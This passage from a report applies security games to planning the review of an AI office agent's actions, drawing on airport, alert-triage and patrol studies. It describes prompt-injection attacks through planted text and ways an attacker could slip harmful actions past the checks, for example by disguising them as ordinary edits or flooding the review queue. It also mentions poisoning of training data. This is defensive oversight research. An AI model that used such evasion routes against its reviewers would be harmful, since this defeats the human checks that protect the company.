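One randomly placed check limits the damage more than two fixed ones. The first check is by far the most valuable. It cuts the worst case by almost half, while the second cuts it by another 1.99 and the third by 1.37. An owner who knows roughly how often attacks occur can compare these reductions with the reviewer's wages when deciding whether to pay for more review.

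Randomizing gains little, however, when a few tools have much larger potential losses than the rest. If the potential losses were still 10 for payments and 8 for the shell but only 1 for each of the other tools, always checking payments and the shell would limit the worst case to 1, and the optimal random policy would lower it only to 0.93. Most owners would reasonably prefer the fixed rule, which is easier to explain and audit. The case for randomizing is strong when the tools left out of a fixed rule can do nearly as much damage as those included.

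The optimal policy's advantage also depends on attackers adapting to what the owner checks. If an attacker instead picks one of the five tools at random, always checking payments and the shell gives the lowest average loss, 2.40, compared with 2.89 for the optimal policy, 3.07 for the proportional rule and 3.60 for equal checks. The agent's own mistakes would produce the same figures if they fell evenly on the five tools. Compared with always checking payments and the shell, the optimal policy loses 0.49 more per attack when attackers don't adapt and 2.88 less when they do, so its average loss is lower if more than about 15% of attacks come from people who adapt. About one in five of the GitHub attacks that Nakibly and Babo counted came from someone who had studied the target, although this does not show that those attackers would have noticed which actions the target sent for review.

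The proportional rule achieves 79% of the optimal policy's improvement over equal checking, and an owner can calculate it by hand. It performs this well because its worst-case loss is limited. Under the rule, an attack on a tool with loss v causes an average loss of v − 2v²/30, which is never more than 3.75, the value it reaches when v is 7.5. More generally, the worst case cannot exceed the sum of all the losses divided by four times the number of checks, as long as the rule does not assign any tool coverage above 100%.

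This ceiling rises as an agent acquires more tools, even harmless ones. For example, an agent might have one payment tool with a possible loss of 10 and fifty minor tools with a possible loss of 1 each. The losses add up to 60, so with two checks the proportional rule inspects only a third of payments, and an attack on payments causes an average loss of 6.67. The optimal policy checks about 90% of payments and limits the worst-case average loss to 0.98. The proportional rule can achieve most of that benefit, but only if the owner first excludes the tools that don't need checking. In this example, that means checking every payment and accepting a possible loss of 1 from a minor tool.

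### Proposals for AI oversight

In February 2026, Kim and colleagues proposed using security games at three stages of a language model's lifecycle. All four authors work at Harvard, and one, Milind Tambe, also worked on ORIGAMI. They presented the paper in May in a track for speculative ideas at AAMAS, the main conference on multi-agent systems.

The first proposal concerns the human judgments that developers use to train models. A dishonest annotator can submit false preferences to change how the model behaves, and the paper cites earlier work in which corrupting 1% to 5% of such data shifted a model's output. The developer would commit to rechecking annotators and samples at random, more often where false data would do the most damage. The second proposal concerns testing before release, when an organization has to divide its evaluators, both people and weaker models, among fields such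 as coding, medicine and law. Medical errors may be rarer than coding errors but more serious, so each field becomes a target with its own payoffs.

The third proposal is the closest to the office agent. A company must assign tasks to several models, some more reliable and more expensive than others. The tasks are the targets, and an attack is either an ordinary failure or a malicious prompt aimed at a task that a weaker model handles. The defender protects a target by assigning it a better model instead of checking what the model does. The paper mentions human approval of critical actions and restrictions on sensitive tools as other uses of limited oversight that a security game could help plan, but it does not develop a game for them. It also does not model an attacker who plants text and chooses among an agent's tools.

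The paper is a proposal and reports no experiments. It does not specify payoffs for any of the three uses or compare a game-based policy with a simpler one, so it offers no evidence on whether the method would beat, for example, checking in proportion to loss. Letting the adversary represent ordinary failures as well as an attacker is also a problem, because ordinary failures do not adapt to what the evaluators do. A developer who knows roughly how often these failures occur should put effort wherever it prevents the most expected harm. A security game would instead prepare for an opponent who adapts, which in the office agent's case raised the average loss from 2.40 to 2.89.

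Kim and colleagues acknowledge that people, weaker models and automated tests make different kinds of errors, and that no existing security game treats all of them as guards in one framework. They add that the payoffs would be hard to estimate and could change quickly. The tasks people give a language model are also open-ended, unlike an airport's fixed list of terminals. They also point out that work done with tools consists of linked steps, so it is unclear what should count as a single target.

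A later paper, *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026), opens with the example of an assistant that reads documents containing planted instructions. In the paper's game, the defender first divides money between finding weaknesses before an attacker does and repairing the system after a break-in. The attacker then decides how much effort to put into searching for a weakness. Majumdar and Chavan derive the cheapest combination that makes searching not worthwhile for the attacker, and the conditions under which a defender should pay for both activities, one, or neither. In their numerical experiments, faster repair shortened break-ins without making them less likely. The model could help a company decide how much to spend on testing its agent and how much on incident response, but it does not cover which of the agent's actions a reviewer should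 inspect.

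## Screening rare attacks among many harmless actions

The five-tool calculation assumed that the office agent uses each tool exactly once per task. A working agent might make one payment and edit thirty files in the same hour. Nearly all of this activity is harmless, and standard patrol models leave harmless activity out. A guard posted at an airport terminal protects it however many travellers pass through, but a reviewer who checks one payment protects only that payment. One review a day covers 100% of payments if the agent makes one a day, and 1% if it makes a hundred.

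If malicious actions were as rare as the attacks that Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub, about one in 3.3 million, a reviewer who checked 110 random actions a day would come across one about every 80 years. At any plausible rate, the reviewer will spend almost all their time on actions that needed no review.

### Threat screening games

Airports face the same problem with passengers. In *One Size Does Not Fit All*, Brown, Sinha and colleagues (2016) present the *threat screening game*, which grew out of joint work with the US Transportation Security Administration. The agency screens about 800 million passengers a year. It used to screen them all alike, then began offering faster screening to people who submit to a background check. Under an initiative called DARMS, screening would depend on both the passenger's risk level and the flight.

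In the game, the screener sorts passengers into categories, each combining a risk level with a flight. An attacker can choose the flight but not the risk level, which the screener assigns using information such as flight history. The screener has several types of equipment, such as X-ray machines and metal detectors, and each type can process a limited number of passengers an hour. Some passengers go through more than one type, and Brown and colleagues call each permitted combination a *team*. The attacker also chooses a method, such as a non-metallic explosive worn on the body, and a team that is good at finding one kind of weapon may be poor at finding another.

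The *effectiveness* of a check is the probability that it catches an attack that is present. *Detection probability* is coverage multiplied by effectiveness, summed over the kinds of check used. Suppose 40 of the 100 passengers in a category go through a scanner that finds a certain weapon 80% of the time, and the other 60 through a metal detector that finds it 10% of the time. An attacker who carries that weapon and poses as one of the 100 faces a detection probability of 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.38.

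Brown and colleagues treat the game as zero-sum, so the screener wants the maximin policy. For a single risk level and a single hour, the linear program chooses how many passengers n(c,t) from each category c to send to each team t:

- Make s, the screener's worst-case expected payoff, as large as possible.
- For every category c and attack method m, s can be at most x·(payoff if caught) + (1 − x)·(payoff if missed), where x is the detection probability.
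- That probability is the sum over teams of E(t,m)·n(c,t)/N(c), where E is the team's effectiveness against the method and N(c) is the number of passengers in the category.
- Every passenger goes to some team, so the n(c,t) for a category add up to N(c).
- No type of equipment handles more passengers than it has capacity for, counting all the teams that use it.

With several risk levels, the screener maximizes the average of the worst cases, weighted by how likely an attacker is to have each level. Unlike patrol models, this model divides by N(c), so protecting a large category of passengers takes many screening resources, even if only one of them could be an attacker.

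The solution is a table of average numbers, and no mix of real schedules can produce some of these tables. Fractions alone don't cause this problem, since a screener can average 61.5 passengers by sending 61 on some days and 62 on others. The problem can arise when checks share equipment. Suppose an agent's owner has three kinds of check, A, B and C, each with time for one action an hour, and wants to apply them in pairs. A table could assign an average of half an action an hour to each of the pairs AB, BC and AC. Each check would then be used exactly once an hour on average, and one and a half actions would be double-checked. But any two of these pairs share a check, so the owner can use only one pair in any actual hour, and no random mix of schedules can average more than one double-checked action an hour. Researchers call such a table *non-implementable*.

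Brown and colleagues prove that every table of averages is achievable only if the limits can be divided into two families. Within each family, any two limits must apply to separate sets of assignments, or one set must contain the other. But limits on shared equipment usually overlap only in part. Their algorithm starts from the best averages and splits the capacity of shared equipment into separate whole-number allotments, staying as close to those averages as it can.

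Finding the best achievable policy is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large case. In *Practical Scalability for Stackelberg Security Games*, Sinha, Schlenker and colleagues (2018) prove that even a good approximation is hard to guarantee, but they describe a method that works well in practice. The 2016 algorithm could handle 110 flights an hour, while up to 220 can leave Atlanta in an hour. The newer method handled 280 and lost less than 1.5% of the solution's quality. Schlenker, Brown and colleagues (2016) prove in *Get Me to My GATE On Time* that without the zero-sum assumption, even the best averages become NP-hard to find when there are several types of attacker.

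Most of this does not apply to an office agent with a few tools. If each action gets at most one check and every check of a given kind takes the same time, the only limits are one limit for each category and one for each kind of check. These limits form the two families that the proof requires, so any averages the program computes can be carried out.

Brown and colleagues tested their method on invented airports, averaging results over 30 random games with five risk levels, five types of equipment, ten teams and three attack methods. The screener lost between 1 and 10 points for a missed attack and none for a detected one. Their algorithm matched the theoretical limit set by the averages. Sorting passengers by risk level and flight gave a better worst case than sorting by risk level alone or treating everyone alike, at every number of flights they tried. In one five-flight example, the other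 two policies protected one flight adequately and left another exposed because they could not move effort between flights. These comparisons support finer categories when the screener's estimates are right, but they included no real attackers, and the screener knew every payoff exactly.

### Prioritizing security alerts

Computer security teams have a similar queue. Monitoring software raises alerts, people investigate them, and most are false. During the 2013 attack on the retailer Target, the software raised alarms, but staff missed them among the others. Schlenker, Xu and colleagues cite this case in *Don’t Bury your Head in Warnings*. They consulted US Air Force experts, then adapted the screening game to alerts. The Air Force's systems generate millions of alerts a day, and thousands remain after automatic filtering.

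In their *cyber-alert allocation game*, analysts take the place of equipment, and they differ in speed and skill. One analyst might need half a shift to resolve a type of alert that another resolves in a fifth, and each analyst's effectiveness varies with the kind of attack. The game categorizes alerts by the system where they arose and their severity. The attacker chooses a system and a method but cannot be sure which alert will follow. In the paper's example, an attack that floods a server with traffic raises a high-severity alert 80% of the time, a medium one 15% and a low one 5%. The defender averages over these possibilities to calculate the attacker's chance of detection. Injection is similarly uncertain, because an agent may use a different tool from the one the attacker intended.

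Differences in speed also produce averages that no schedule can achieve. If an alert takes 0.4 of a shift, simple division gives 2.5 alerts per shift, but an analyst can finish at most two whole alerts in a shift, so no mix of shifts averages 2.5. This matters when each person handles a few long investigations. For a reviewer who does 110 short checks a day, rounding down loses about one check.

With 20 systems, ten analysts, five attack methods and four types of alert, the game-based policy gave an average loss of 7.52, on a scale where a missed attack causes a loss of between 1 and 10. That was 17% lower than the 9.09 from taking the highest-priority alerts from the most critical systems first. Allocating analysts at random gave 9.65. As in the airport experiments, all the payoffs were random and the simulated attacker always chose the best response.

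*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Alert Prioritization* (Laszka, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2017) uses real logs from the medical records system of Vanderbilt University's hospital, where the worry is that an employee will look up a neighbour or a colleague. Over five weekdays in 2016, 14,531 users accessed patient records 8,481,767 times. Six rules, such as "the employee and the patient have the same surname", produced 863,989 alerts. In the three departments studied in detail, the rules raised 17,992 to 22,535 alerts a day between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m.

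In the game studied by Laszka and colleagues, the auditor draws a random order of alert types each day and works through them until time runs out. The auditor catches an attack only if there is time to reach its alert, which depends on how many false alerts come first. Finding the best probabilities for the orders is again NP-hard, but a fast method came very close to the optimum on a sample of 12 patients. They compared that method only with the exact solution, so their experiment shows that the calculation is feasible but not how much it improves on a simple rule.

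Yan, Li and colleagues (2018) made that comparison in *Get Your Workload in Order*, using 28 workdays and 48.6 million accesses from the same hospital. They capped the time the auditor may spend on each alert type, so that one busy type cannot use up all the auditor's time. Their seven types averaged about 420 alerts a day in total, and some varied widely. For example, alerts about employees living within half a mile of the patient averaged 114 a day with a standard deviation of 80. The game-based policy beat random orders, random caps and a fixed order that began with the most damaging violations. The fixed order tended to do very badly because the simulated employees could predict it.

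When the auditor had time for 90 investigations a day, enough to cover less than a quarter of the alerts, the game-based policy deterred every potential offender. This result depends on punishment. Yan and colleagues assumed that an employee would gain between 10 and 27 from snooping undetected and lose 15 if caught, figures they acknowledge choosing ad hoc. In a follow-up, *To Warn or Not to Warn*, Yan (2019) reports that well-chosen warnings improve the auditor's result further. These deterrents may not work on a stranger who plants text in an email, who has no job to lose and may never see a warning.

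An auditor can also adjust to the alerts waiting each day. In *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2020) let both sides see how many alerts of each type are waiting. The attacker also knows the defender's policy, but not which alerts the defender will draw next. There are far too many possible policies to list, so Tong and colleagues trained neural networks for both sides. They repeatedly trained a new attacker against the current mix of defender policies and a new defender against the current mix of attackers, stopping when neither side gained much from another round.

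On recorded network traffic, the trained policy did 50% better than spreading investigations evenly over alert types, which itself did much better than using the priorities built into Suricata, a widely used intrusion detector. On credit card fraud, the trained policy typically did at least 25% better than the alternatives, and the methods of Laszka and Yan sometimes did worse than an even spread because they don't account for what is in the queue. Yan's method did 7% better than the trained policy against a simple attacker who went for the most valuable fraud first, but an attacker who adapted could make that method's result nearly 21% worse.

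Fixed priorities did better than random allocation in the Air Force example and worse in the network study. Both are simulations with invented costs. Which method does better seems to depend on how easily an attacker can find something valuable that the priorities leave out.

### A day with a thousand actions

The parts of these games correspond fairly closely to the parts of an agent's workload.

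| Part of the game | Airport | Security alerts | Office agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item to check | Passenger | Alert | Action |
| Category | Risk level and flight | System and severity | Tool, arguments, and what the agent has read |
| Limited resource | Equipment capacity per hour | Analysts' time | Human reviews and automated checks per day |
| Attacker's method | Type of weapon | Type of intrusion | Way of disguising the harmful action |
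| Outside the attacker's control | Risk level | Which alert the attack sets off | Whether the agent reads outside text at all |

Suppose the office agent makes 100 payments and 900 file edits a day. As before, a successful attack costs the company 10 through a payment and 4 through a file edit. Each day, the owner has capacity for 110 human reviews, which catch an attack with probability 0.9, and 600 automated checks by a second program, which catch one with probability 0.5. These probabilities, like the losses, are invented. Each action gets at most one check, so 290 actions a day go unchecked.

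If every action were an attack, these checks would catch an average of 110 × 0.9 + 600 × 0.5 = 399. The owner has to divide these 399 expected detections between payments and edits. For both attacks to have the same expected loss k, the detection probability must be 1 − k/10 for payments and 1 − k/4 for edits. So 100(1 − k/10) + 900(1 − k/4) = 399, which gives k = 601/235, or about 2.56. The table compares this policy with two simpler ones. "Random" means the program assigns the 710 checks without regard to the tool. "Payments first" means a person reviews every payment, and the remaining ten human reviews and all the automated checks go to randomly chosen edits.

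| Policy | Detection, payments | Detection, edits | Loss, payment | Loss, edit | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.40 | 0.40 | 6.01 | 2.40 | 6.01 |
| Payments first | 0.90 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 2.63 | 2.63 |
| Equalizing | 0.74 | 0.36 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 2.56 |

Sorting actions by tool more than halves the worst case. Solving the game then improves on the payments-first rule by only 0.07. The gain was much larger in the five-tool example because the fixed rule there left three tools unprotected, whereas here it still covers two thirds of the edits. There are also so many edits that exchanging 39 human reviews of payments for 39 automated checks of edits raises detection among the edits by less than two percentage points.

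Most owners could reasonably adopt the payments-first rule, as long as the program randomly picks which edits to check. If it checked edits in the order they arrived until the checks ran out, an attacker could wait until the afternoon, and the worst case would return to 4.

Because volume matters so much, raising the automated check's effectiveness from 0.5 to 0.6 would lower the worst case from 2.56 to 2.30, as much as adding 67 human reviews a day. If the check wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless actions it examined and a person had to clear each one, these false alarms would take up about 30 of the 110 human reviews and raise the worst case from 2.56 to 2.67.

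The owner can implement the equalizing policy in more than one way, such as sending 61 payments to people and 39 to the automated check, or sending 83 to people and leaving 17 unchecked. Both versions give payments a detection probability of about 0.74 and leave the same total effort for edits. They are equivalent only if the automated check catches every kind of attack equally well. Suppose it catches 80% of crude attacks and 20% of carefully disguised ones, which still averages 0.5. An attacker who knew this would always use the disguise, and the worst case would rise to 3.73 for the first version and 3.36 for the second. This is why Brown and colleagues give each team a separate effectiveness for each attack method. An owner who knows only the average should choose the second version, which relies on people rather than the automated check to screen payments.

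Using both human review and the automated check on the same action is usually wasteful. If the two miss attacks independently, adding the automated check to an action that a person has already reviewed raises the chance of detecting an attack from 0.90 to 0.95, whereas adding it to an unreviewed action raises that chance from 0 to 0.50.

### Arguments matter more than tools

The example treats all payments as equally dangerous, but a payment to a new account is riskier than one to a long-standing supplier. Both go through the same tool, with different arguments. Suppose 10 of the 100 payments go to new accounts, where an attack would cause a loss of 10, and tampering with one of the other 90 would cause a loss of at most 1. Suppose also that 50 of the 900 edits change scripts or settings, where an attack would cause a loss of 4, and the other 850 change ordinary documents, where the loss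 would be 1.

The owner can now send the 60 risky actions to people, which lowers the worst case from 2.56 to 1.00 even if nobody checks the other 940. The worst case falls to 0.64 if the ten new-account payments also get the automated check and the remaining capacity goes to randomly chosen ordinary actions, assuming the automated check and the human reviewers miss attacks independently. Sorting actions well therefore lowers the worst case far more than adjusting the odds of checking each tool.

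The gain lasts only if an attacker cannot pass off a dangerous action as an ordinary one. A program can compare a payee with a list, but will have much more trouble recognizing which documents matter. An attacker might have the agent change a supplier's bank details in a spreadsheet. The program would classify this as an ordinary edit, and the next payment to a long-standing supplier would go to the thief. Airport screeners also assume that attackers will pose as low-risk passengers where they can, but the screeners know what is at stake on each flight. An agent's owner may not learn how important a file was until someone has altered it.

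Some features are harder for an attacker to choose, and these are the closest equivalent to the airport's risk level. Planted text can affect an agent only after the agent has read it, and a program can record whether a task has involved any outside text. Suppose that only 30 of the payments and 270 of the edits come from tasks that involved outside text. If the owner checks only those 300 actions, the same capacity brings the worst case down to 1.50 without any finer sorting of arguments. The owner would gain little if the agent reads the company inbox for nearly every task. The program must also track outside text that the agent saves, or an instruction copied into a company file on Monday would count as the company's own on Tuesday.

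### Filling the queue

Both the screening game and the alert games take the number of harmless items as given. Yan and colleagues put the probability that attackers successfully manipulate the alert counts at "almost zero", arguing that the effort would outweigh the value of a few undetected violations. That is plausible for a hospital employee, who would have to open hundreds of records under a personal login. But anyone can send a company a thousand emails, and an agent that acts on each one will produce as many actions as the sender wants.

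How much extra harmless actions help the attacker depends on the type of action. If harmless requests double the number of file edits to 1,800, the worst-case expected loss under the best policy rises from 2.56 to 3.26. More edits cannot push it above 4, because an unchecked malicious edit causes a loss of at most 4 and the owner can still check enough payments to keep the expected loss from them within the same limit.

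Extra payments do more harm. If someone submits enough small refund claims to bring the total to 200 payments a day, people can review only 110 of them under the payments-first rule. The worst-case loss is 5.05 if the rest go through unchecked, but 2.87 if they go to the automated check, which is almost as good as the best policy for that workload. So a defender needs to decide in advance how to handle payments that people can't review. At 2,000 payments a day, the loss would be 8.00 even under the best policy, and the owner would do better to cap the number of payments than to divide up the checks.

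The policy of Tong and colleagues responds to the queue because it chooses what to inspect from the current counts. They also add a simple rule that an agent's owner could copy without any training. The defender should investigate every alert of a type that harmless activity never triggers. For the office agent, an attempt to edit the review program's settings file would qualify. Investigating such alerts takes almost no capacity on a normal day, and an attacker cannot hide one by flooding the queue with harmless edits.

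### Checks that delay work

Checks also make people wait, which the original screening game leaves out. Shah, Sinha and colleagues (2019) point out in *Solving Online Threat Screening Games using Constrained Action Space Reinforcement Learning* that the game assumes the screener knows how many passengers will arrive each hour and can screen them all within that hour, with no machine idle. In practice, passengers arrive in bursts before their flights. In the summer of 2016, the average delay for air passengers in Chicago jumped to two hours.

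An agent's work can bunch up in the same way. At 110 human reviews per eight-hour day, each review takes about 4.4 minutes. If 40 invoices arrive overnight and the agent tries to pay them all at 9:00, a single reviewer who must approve every payment will finish just before noon. If people review only 61% of payments and the automated check handles the rest, about 24 payments wait for the reviewer, who finishes around 10:45.

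Shah and colleagues' method assigns each passenger's screening on arrival, based on the current length of each queue. The screener first sets a limit on risk, which in effect fixes a minimum detection probability for every passenger. Within that limit, a trained program picks the teams that keep waiting times low. In simulations based on flight times from a busy airport, an older method had the same risk, but its average delay was 25% longer on average and up to twice as long. The new method's advantage shrank when arrivals were more evenly spread, because there were fewer quiet periods to use.

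The office agent's owner could apply the same idea to the two versions of the equalizing policy. When the reviewer has time, 83% of payments would go to a person. When the queue is long, 61% would, and the automated check would handle the rest, which keeps the stated detection probability at 0.74. But this makes busy mornings the best time for a disguised attack, because the weaker check then handles the most payments. An attacker can make a morning busy by sending invoices.

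## What the field deployments showed

The policies compared so far were tested against simulated attackers, but security agencies have also used Stackelberg games to schedule real guards. Milind Tambe's research group, then at the University of Southern California, built the best-known systems, which include ARMOR for airport police, IRIS for air marshals, PROTECT for the Coast Guard and PAWS for rangers in wildlife parks. The group also ran a 21-day trial with fare inspectors on the Los Angeles Metro. The deployments show that agencies can work with random schedules, but they give much weaker evidence that the schedules stop attackers who study them.

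### Checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport

The police at Los Angeles International Airport had too few officers and dogs to watch every road and terminal. From August 2007, they used a program called ARMOR to decide when and where to set up vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport, and which of the eight terminals the dog teams should patrol. Its developers set the payoffs by asking security experts how serious an attack on each place would be, and they allowed for several types of attacker. The police could override any schedule but did not. Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010), in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, interpret this as confidence in the program, though staff may also find it easier to accept a schedule than to justify changing it.

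Before ARMOR, the police ran one checkpoint a day, kept it in the same place all day and rotated through the possible sites in a fixed order. Anyone who watched for long enough could have predicted the next site. ARMOR moved the checkpoints during the day and favoured the more important sites. But the security budget also rose, and the police began to run several checkpoints a day. If the airport became safer after 2007, the extra checkpoints may explain it as well as the better schedule does.

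Taylor and colleagues list seven stops in January 2009 that turned up firearms. One turned up 16 handguns, four rifles, another pistol and an assault rifle. They call the record encouraging but not conclusive. Three of the seven stops led to no arrest, so the people carrying guns were not necessarily planning an attack. Nobody knows how many weapons got through the checkpoints, and there is no published count from before ARMOR to compare with.

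In ARMOR's own model, three dog teams on its schedule protected the terminals better than six teams on a uniform random schedule, which treats every terminal alike. ARMOR's schedule is by construction the best one for the payoffs in the model, so this result shows how large the advantage would be if the experts' payoffs were right, but not whether they were right.

Taylor and colleagues also tested how much the schedules depended on those payoffs. When they quadrupled the police's losses from successful attacks, the schedules for one and three checkpoints stayed the same and the schedule for two barely changed. This is a mild test, because the attacker's payoffs largely determine the coverage in the standard game, and the test left those unchanged. They acknowledge that arbitrary changes in the payoffs can change the best schedule arbitrarily. More reassuringly, the police in the dog-patrol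 game did about equally well whether an attacker indifferent between targets chose the one that was best for the police, the worst one or one at random.

In laboratory experiments, paid volunteers played a game in which they tried to steal gold guarded by pirates. ARMOR's method beat uniform random guarding both when the volunteers knew nothing about the guards' policy and when they knew it exactly. This is evidence that the method works against people as well as against the attackers in its mathematical model, but volunteers playing for small sums may not behave like terrorists.

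### Coast Guard patrols in Boston

PROTECT began scheduling patrol boats in the port of Boston in April 2011. Contracted risk analysts valued each target by the economic damage, injuries and deaths an attack there would cause. Each PROTECT patrol started and ended at the boats' base and had a start time, a list of areas to visit and an activity for each area. Longer activities had a higher assumed chance of catching an attacker. Unlike ARMOR and IRIS, PROTECT allowed for attackers who do not always pick the best target.

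The first version planned the boats' movements from one target to the next, which the Coast Guard saw as micromanaging its crews. The developers then grouped nearby targets into nine patrol areas. That gave the crews more discretion and reduced the number of travel times the model needed.

Shieh and colleagues published charts of how often boats visited each area on each day of the week, with the exact counts obscured for security. Before PROTECT, patrols peaked on the fifth day and dropped sharply on the second. The ranking of areas by visits also changed from day to day, although the value of the targets did not. After PROTECT, the second-day gap disappeared, and the more valuable areas consistently received more visits. The Coast Guard had meanwhile redrawn its patrol areas into fewer, larger ones, so individual areas can't be compared before and after. The charts do show that crews carried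 out a schedule with the intended pattern, which has to happen before the schedule can affect an attacker.

The Coast Guard also set up a team of mock attackers to assess the port as people linked to al-Qaeda might see it. The team judged that the patrols deterred attacks better after PROTECT than before, but Shieh and colleagues give no figures for this judgment. The team had also given the crews better guidance on how to patrol, and they credit the improvement to the guidance and PROTECT together. Because the team had advised the crews, it was not an independent judge of the result.

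Crews had documented no illicit activity in the port before PROTECT but reported some afterwards. One industry partner remarked that "the Coast Guard seems to be everywhere, all the time." The Coast Guard had added no boats or crews, so extra resources, the main alternative explanation for ARMOR's results, cannot explain the change. But new guidance and activities could have increased reports even under the old schedule.

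Staff questioned whether the schedules were really random. One area kept recurring because its value was about ten times that of the areas the boats rarely visited. In 60 days of test schedules, no patrol began at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m., which looked like a fault but was consistent with chance. If each of the 24 hours is equally likely, about two of them will on average go unused in 60 draws. An agent's owner can expect similar complaints. At 10% coverage, there is a 12% chance that none of the next 20 emails will go to a reviewer, and an employee who notices the gap may be tempted to adjust the program.

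### Air marshals and park rangers

The US Federal Air Marshal Service began using IRIS in 2009 to choose flights for its armed officers. IRIS values a flight by factors such as the number of passengers, the cities and countries it connects and any special event that raises the risk. It then builds tours that an officer can fly, with enough time between flights. In their brief account, Shieh and colleagues mention neither a staff override nor a field comparison with the previous method.

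The service's own estimates of risk have drawn criticism. According to *Federal Air Marshal Service* (2016), an audit by GAO, the investigative office of the US Congress, the service deployed marshals partly according to risk but could take better account of it. A former air marshal writing in HSToday quotes the audit as finding that the service had consulted 30 experts on their "intuitive, qualitative perceptions" of threats and vulnerabilities. The audit covers the service's whole deployment strategy, not IRIS in particular, but it illustrates a difficulty for any such program, whose results are limited by the quality of the values people give it.

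PAWS had more data, because poachers strike often and leave snares behind. Early versions based the payoffs on animal density in each part of a park, and later ones used the rangers' patrol records to predict where snares would be. In field tests in Uganda and Cambodia, researchers sent rangers to areas that the program had rated as higher or lower risk, without telling them the ratings. The rangers found more signs of poaching in the areas rated higher risk. These results support the predictions, but researchers did not compare a random patrol policy with a fixed one in these tests, and finding more snares does not show that poachers set fewer.

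### Fare inspection on the Los Angeles Metro

The strongest field evidence comes from a setting with much lower stakes. At the time of the trial, the Los Angeles Metro had about 300,000 rail riders a day and no barriers to stop people without tickets. Sheriff's officers checked tickets on trains and in stations. *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty* (Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues, 2014) models each rider as an attacker who knows the odds of inspection and buys a $1.50 ticket unless the expected fine is lower than the fare. With a fine of $100, a 1.5% chance of inspection is enough to make buying a ticket worthwhile.

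An earlier program, TRUSTS, gave each team a list of trains and stations with exact times. In five trials by the Sheriff's Department, interruptions broke four of the schedules. An officer who stops to write a citation misses the next train, and the rest of the list no longer applies. Delle Fave and colleagues replaced the list with a policy that specifies, for every station and time, the probability of each possible next move. An officer who had fallen behind could enter their current location in a smartphone app and receive a new schedule from there.

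A simulation varied how often such delays occurred. Six teams patrolled one line for three hours, and each delay lasted ten minutes. As the chance of a delay rose from zero to 25%, revenue fell by 75.4% if a team abandoned its schedule after the first interruption, by 37.0% if it chose its later moves arbitrarily, and by only 3.6% if it followed the adaptable policy. When teams abandoned their schedules, even a 5% chance of delay raised the share of riders who evaded the fare from 11.2% to 74.3%. The effect is so large partly because the simulated riders know the exact chance of inspection and stop paying as soon as it falls below the threshold.

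The simulated losses came from what happened after an interruption, which is easy to leave out of a monitoring plan. A reviewer of agent actions will also be called away, and software with no instructions for that may let the rest of the day's payments through.

The field trial took place on the Blue Line, which has 22 stations, over 21 weekdays in July and August 2013. Each day the Sheriff's Department picked two officers, who patrolled for up to two hours. They followed game-theoretic schedules on 11 days and uniform random schedules, which gave every available next move the same probability, on ten. Both kinds of schedule could be updated after a delay. The researchers did not tell the officers which kind they had.

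Because some patrols ended early, Delle Fave and colleagues compared results per 30 minutes. A capture is any warning, citation or arrest.

| | Game-theoretic | Uniform random |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 11 | 10 |
| Total patrol minutes | 855 | 765 |
| Riders checked per 30 minutes | 96.77 | 60.85 |
| Captures per 30 minutes | 15.52 | 9.55 |
| Warnings per 30 minutes | 10.42 | 6.48 |
| Citations per 30 minutes | 5.03 | 3.07 |
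| Changes of schedule after a delay | 18 | 16 |
| Voluntary changes of schedule | 0 | 8 |

Officers on the game-theoretic schedules caught 63% more people per half hour than officers on random schedules, and checked 59% more riders. The share of checked riders who were caught was nearly the same, 16.0% under the game-theoretic schedules and 15.7% under the random ones, so roughly 94% of the gain in captures came from checking more people. The program used the timetable and each station's passenger numbers to send officers where there were riders to check.

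This limits what we can conclude about agents from the trial. An inspector loses time on a quiet platform, but a reviewer with a queue of actions can always open another one. Reviewing agent actions at random therefore avoids the wasted time that accounts for most of the difference on the Metro. A better policy would have to improve on random review by choosing actions where an attack is more likely or more damaging, and on the Metro the share of checks that caught someone hardly changed.

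The officers could also leave a schedule voluntarily if they thought another place would be more productive. They did this on eight of the ten days with random schedules and never on the game-theoretic ones. Delle Fave and colleagues conclude that the officers were mostly satisfied with the game-theoretic schedules, and that the random schedules did worse even though they benefited from the officers' own knowledge. The record of voluntary changes also shows how staff would have altered a policy they distrusted. Delays averaging 12 minutes occurred about once every 48 minutes of patrol with both kinds of schedule, so the ability to replan was necessary.

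The trial was small, and it did not assign schedules to days at random. The paper's main text describes officers alternating between the two kinds of schedule by week, while a footnote describes pairs of days, with the game-theoretic schedule on the first day and the random one on the second. Delle Fave and colleagues found statistically significant differences in captures, warnings, citations and riders checked, but they treated each half-hour as an independent observation. Half-hours on the same day share the same two officers and similar conditions, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than the tests suggest.

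They also did not compare the game-theoretic schedules with the most obvious alternative, posting officers at the busiest places. They acknowledge that this might have caught as many people or more, and that they had too little time to test it. They argue that riders would eventually learn where officers at fixed posts stood and avoid them, but a 21-day trial is too short for that weakness to show.

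The riders had no time to study the random policy either, because officers patrolled only one line, for at most two hours a day, over 21 days. Delle Fave and colleagues therefore say that the trial in effect tested a maximin strategy and not the response of an attacker who observes the policy. The game is zero-sum, so the maximin and Stackelberg strategies are the same. But the results show only how the schedule performed against riders who behaved as they already did. Security agencies adopt Stackelberg games because they expect attackers to watch and adapt, and the best field trial has no data on such attackers.

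A longer trial would need a different measure, because a successful schedule would catch fewer people over time if riders learned the odds of inspection and began to buy tickets. Researchers would have to estimate the share of all riders who evade the fare, for instance by checking everyone on a random sample of trains. Delle Fave and colleagues suggest a trial of about a year to see how riders react, but note that security agencies usually avoid long experiments because such trials interfere with daily work.

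### Measuring attacks that do not happen

Counterterrorism agencies find it harder than fare inspectors to measure whether their defences work, because attacks are rare and nobody can count the ones that people decided against. Taylor and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of evidence. Calculations are exact and easy to run, but they depend on the model's assumptions. Laboratory volunteers make human mistakes, though they differ from real attackers. Experts can spot obvious flaws but rarely give a number that an agency could weigh against cost. Mock attacks test the real defences, but they are expensive, hard to repeat and dangerous if the guards do not know about them.

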